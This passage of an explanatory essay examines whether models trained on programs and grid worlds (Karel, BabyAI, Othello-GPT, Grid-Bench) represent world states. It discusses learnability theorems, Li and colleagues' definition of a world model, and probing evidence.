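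This impossibility depends on requiring the learner to be perfect over an unlimited range. If *n* could never exceed 1,000, the learner could find the relevant value of *m* in about ten questions by halving the range each time. And because the definition allows no mistakes, a learner could fail even if it was right about every program anyone will ever write. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge both points. They prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar limit there.

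Jin and Rinard answer that the theorem rests on strong assumptions that Karel doesn't meet. This seems right. The simplified Karel language has no variables and no secret number. If we take an operation's value to be the change it makes to a grid, then "turnRight" has the same value in every program, and Karel falls under the first theorem.

That theorem doesn't predict the Karel result either, because it concerns a coarser kind of meaning. Four right turns leave the robot as it was, so they have the same value as doing nothing, but their traces differ. A learner could meet Merrill and colleagues' criterion by giving every program an arbitrary code number that depends only on its overall effect, and those numbers would not encode any intermediate states.

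The theorems also concern an ideal learner, not a trained network. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on language models trained on expressions of propositional logic. The models could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values when the language was strongly transparent, but this ability dropped substantially when the researchers removed transparency and left the rest of the language unchanged. Context-dependent meaning therefore seems harder to learn in practice too, even without the infinite cases in the proof.

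### From "meaning" to "program semantics"

*Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, the 2023 version of the Karel paper, concluded that "meaning is learnable from form". It set out to reject the hypothesis that language models trained on next-token prediction can't assign meaning to text. The 2024 version has a narrower title, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. It set out to reject the narrower hypothesis that such models of code don't model the formal semantics of the programming language. The later paper still uses the word "meaning", but its main claim no longer depends on what the word means outside programming.

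The earlier version also argued against a second hypothesis, that such models can only repeat surface correlations from their training text. Its main evidence was that the model's programs were shorter than those in the training set. Greedy decoding could produce this difference even if the model had copied the training distribution exactly. "turnLeft" and "turnRight, turnRight, turnRight" have the same result, but each added operation makes a particular random program five times rarer, so the shortest program that fits a set of grids is usually the most probable. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the result is specific to greedy decoding. Better evidence against the hypothesis is that the model found programs that fit grids it had never seen, which is hard to do with surface correlations.

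### A definition of "world model"

"World model" is as contested a term as "meaning", but it has a definition that researchers can test. Li and colleagues, whose paper came up in the background section, describe a network that receives an observation of a world and computes an output in two stages:

world → input → activations → output

A world model is a simplified description of the world that satisfies the equation

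φ(world) = g(activations)

Here φ is a function that simplifies the world's state, and g is a function of the activations. In the four-by-four world, φ might take the true state and return "east", while g might be a linear probe for direction. The equation requires φ and g to return the same value.

Without further limits, every network would pass, because one could choose any g and define φ as its output. Li and colleagues therefore restrict both g and φ to simple functions. A simple φ might be any description that a person can readily understand.

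Two more conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function could get the same answer from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of many concepts, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model built it. The world model must also be "emergent", as defined in the background section, meaning that no simple function could get the answer from the output.

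None of these conditions requires the network to use what it represents. Li and colleagues add that requirement in their definition of a "causal" world model, in which some aspect of the output follows from the simplified description. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed that neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The neuron is causal but not "causally complete", because it doesn't determine which character comes next.

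Real networks almost never satisfy such equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, with how good it must be depending on the context. They allow that a probe could count as evidence if it does much better than chance, even if it is far from perfect. In that case, the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour, and the network may use various shortcuts for the rest.

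### Do Karel and BabyAI qualify?

| Condition | Karel | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| φ is simple | Met | Met |
| A simple g reads the state | Partly met | Met for location, partly met for objects, untested for direction |
| Learned | Untested in the 2024 model | Met for location, doubtful for objects on the whole board |
| Emergent | Untested, but probably met for position | Untested, but probably met for location |
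| Causal | Untested | Untested |

For Karel, the second row depends on which probes count as simple. Semantic content for the state already reached was 64% with a linear probe and 86% with the largest probe. Someone who accepts only linear functions would have to call 64% a good approximation. The BabyAI location result is 99.5%, but it comes from a small neural network, and nobody has published a linear result.

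Li and colleagues suggest trying the same kind of probe on a random network to check whether a world model is learned. Yun and colleagues did this, and the location score was only 10.2%. The result for objects on the whole board is more doubtful, because copying the initial board scores higher than the trained network, and few functions are simpler than copying. The 2024 Karel paper includes neither a random network nor a probe on the raw input. In the 2023 version, the linear probe for direction started at chance level before training, which is encouraging, but the untrained model was also writing different programs.

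Nobody has tried to read the state from the output of either model. The probabilities of a few operations or actions are unlikely to reveal where an agent stands, but they may reveal whether an obstacle is in front of a robot, because a model that avoids wasted steps should rarely output "move" when one is.

Testing whether the Karel states are causal would also require different measurements. The definition divides a network at a point where everything later depends only on the activations there. In a transformer, those are the activations of one layer at all tokens. Jin and Rinard instead averaged activations across the layers at a single token, and the model's output can't be computed from that average.

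On the available evidence, the blindfolded model's record of its location comes closest to meeting the definition, but it has not been tested for causal use, a test Othello-GPT has passed. Even a model that met every condition might not encode what its actions do, because Li and colleagues' conditions cover only states and leave the effects of actions to later work. It could therefore fail every test with withheld transitions. This is one reason to treat world modelling as several capacities, as Beckmann and colleagues propose.

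*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets higher standards for "understanding" and distinguishes three levels. At the first, a model has an internal feature that unites the different ways one thing can appear. At the second, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the third, it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that captures the principle behind them. The Karel and BabyAI results point towards the second level, but Beckmann and Queloz require a representation to play a causal role. The third would require something like one rule for "move" that works in every cell, and neither experiment tested for that.

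### What small models can establish about large ones

Othello-GPT is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can never lead a model to represent the states behind its text, since a claim of impossibility needs only one counterexample to refute it. Karel and BabyAI add weaker cases in worlds with random starting layouts. The refutation matters because people have made roughly this claim.

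These results don't establish that large language models represent the situations they write about, or how often they do. The Karel text gives the complete and correct state of the world before and after every program, while ordinary text often contains errors and rarely describes a situation completely. Such differences can matter greatly, since taxi models trained on the same streets with the same objective learned a precise map from random walks but not from shortest paths. If the choice of routes through one city can have this effect, probe scores from Karel can't predict what a model will represent after training on web text.

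The small models also use different mechanisms. The transformers trained on grid walks averaged all their moves, the taxi model updated a running position, and Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules. A large model might use any of these, or different ones for different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms in large models exist alongside memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts, so it makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether the model as a whole understands. Li and colleagues similarly suspect that world models in general-purpose systems will be "local", meaning they apply only in certain contexts.

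### Large models on prompted grid tasks

In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six large models a starting grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules and a list of up to 64 events, such as moving an object until something blocks it. The models had to return the complete final grid in one response, without tools. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

The best of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 95% of cases after one event and 13% after 64. Small errors add up over a long sequence. A model that handled each event correctly 95% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would be right only about 4% of the time after 64 events. A score of 13% corresponds to about 97% per event, although this rough calculation ignores the large differences between types of event. The wrong answers also contained much correct information. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got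 81.6% of cells right on average, compared with 51.0% for copying the starting grid.

The number of dimensions mattered too. After 16 events, the same model solved 49 of 64 two-dimensional cases but only 17 of 64 four-dimensional ones, although the grids had almost the same number of cells. These figures come from tests of six models and are little evidence of what newer ones can do.

Grid-Bench differs from the Karel and BabyAI experiments in three ways. The prompt states the rules, so the models don't have to discover them from examples. The final state is the required output, so any representation of it would fail the "emergent" condition. And the models could use up to 128,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer combined, which is enough to write out the grid after each event. A model that does this can read the intermediate states from its own text and has less need to encode them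 in advance.

A model's score therefore wouldn't show whether it tracks states it never writes down. The taxi model, for example, encoded the right intersection and still made illegal turns. Xu and colleagues note that connecting their results to internal representations would take evidence about the intermediate computation. The results also don't settle the argument with Bender and Koller, because developers often train such models on images and feedback about their answers as well as text.

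A closer counterpart to the Karel experiment would use a large model with public weights. Researchers could give it a grid and a list of events, prevent it from writing anything before its final answer, and probe its activations after each event. They could then edit the encoded grid and check whether the final answer changes to match the edit.
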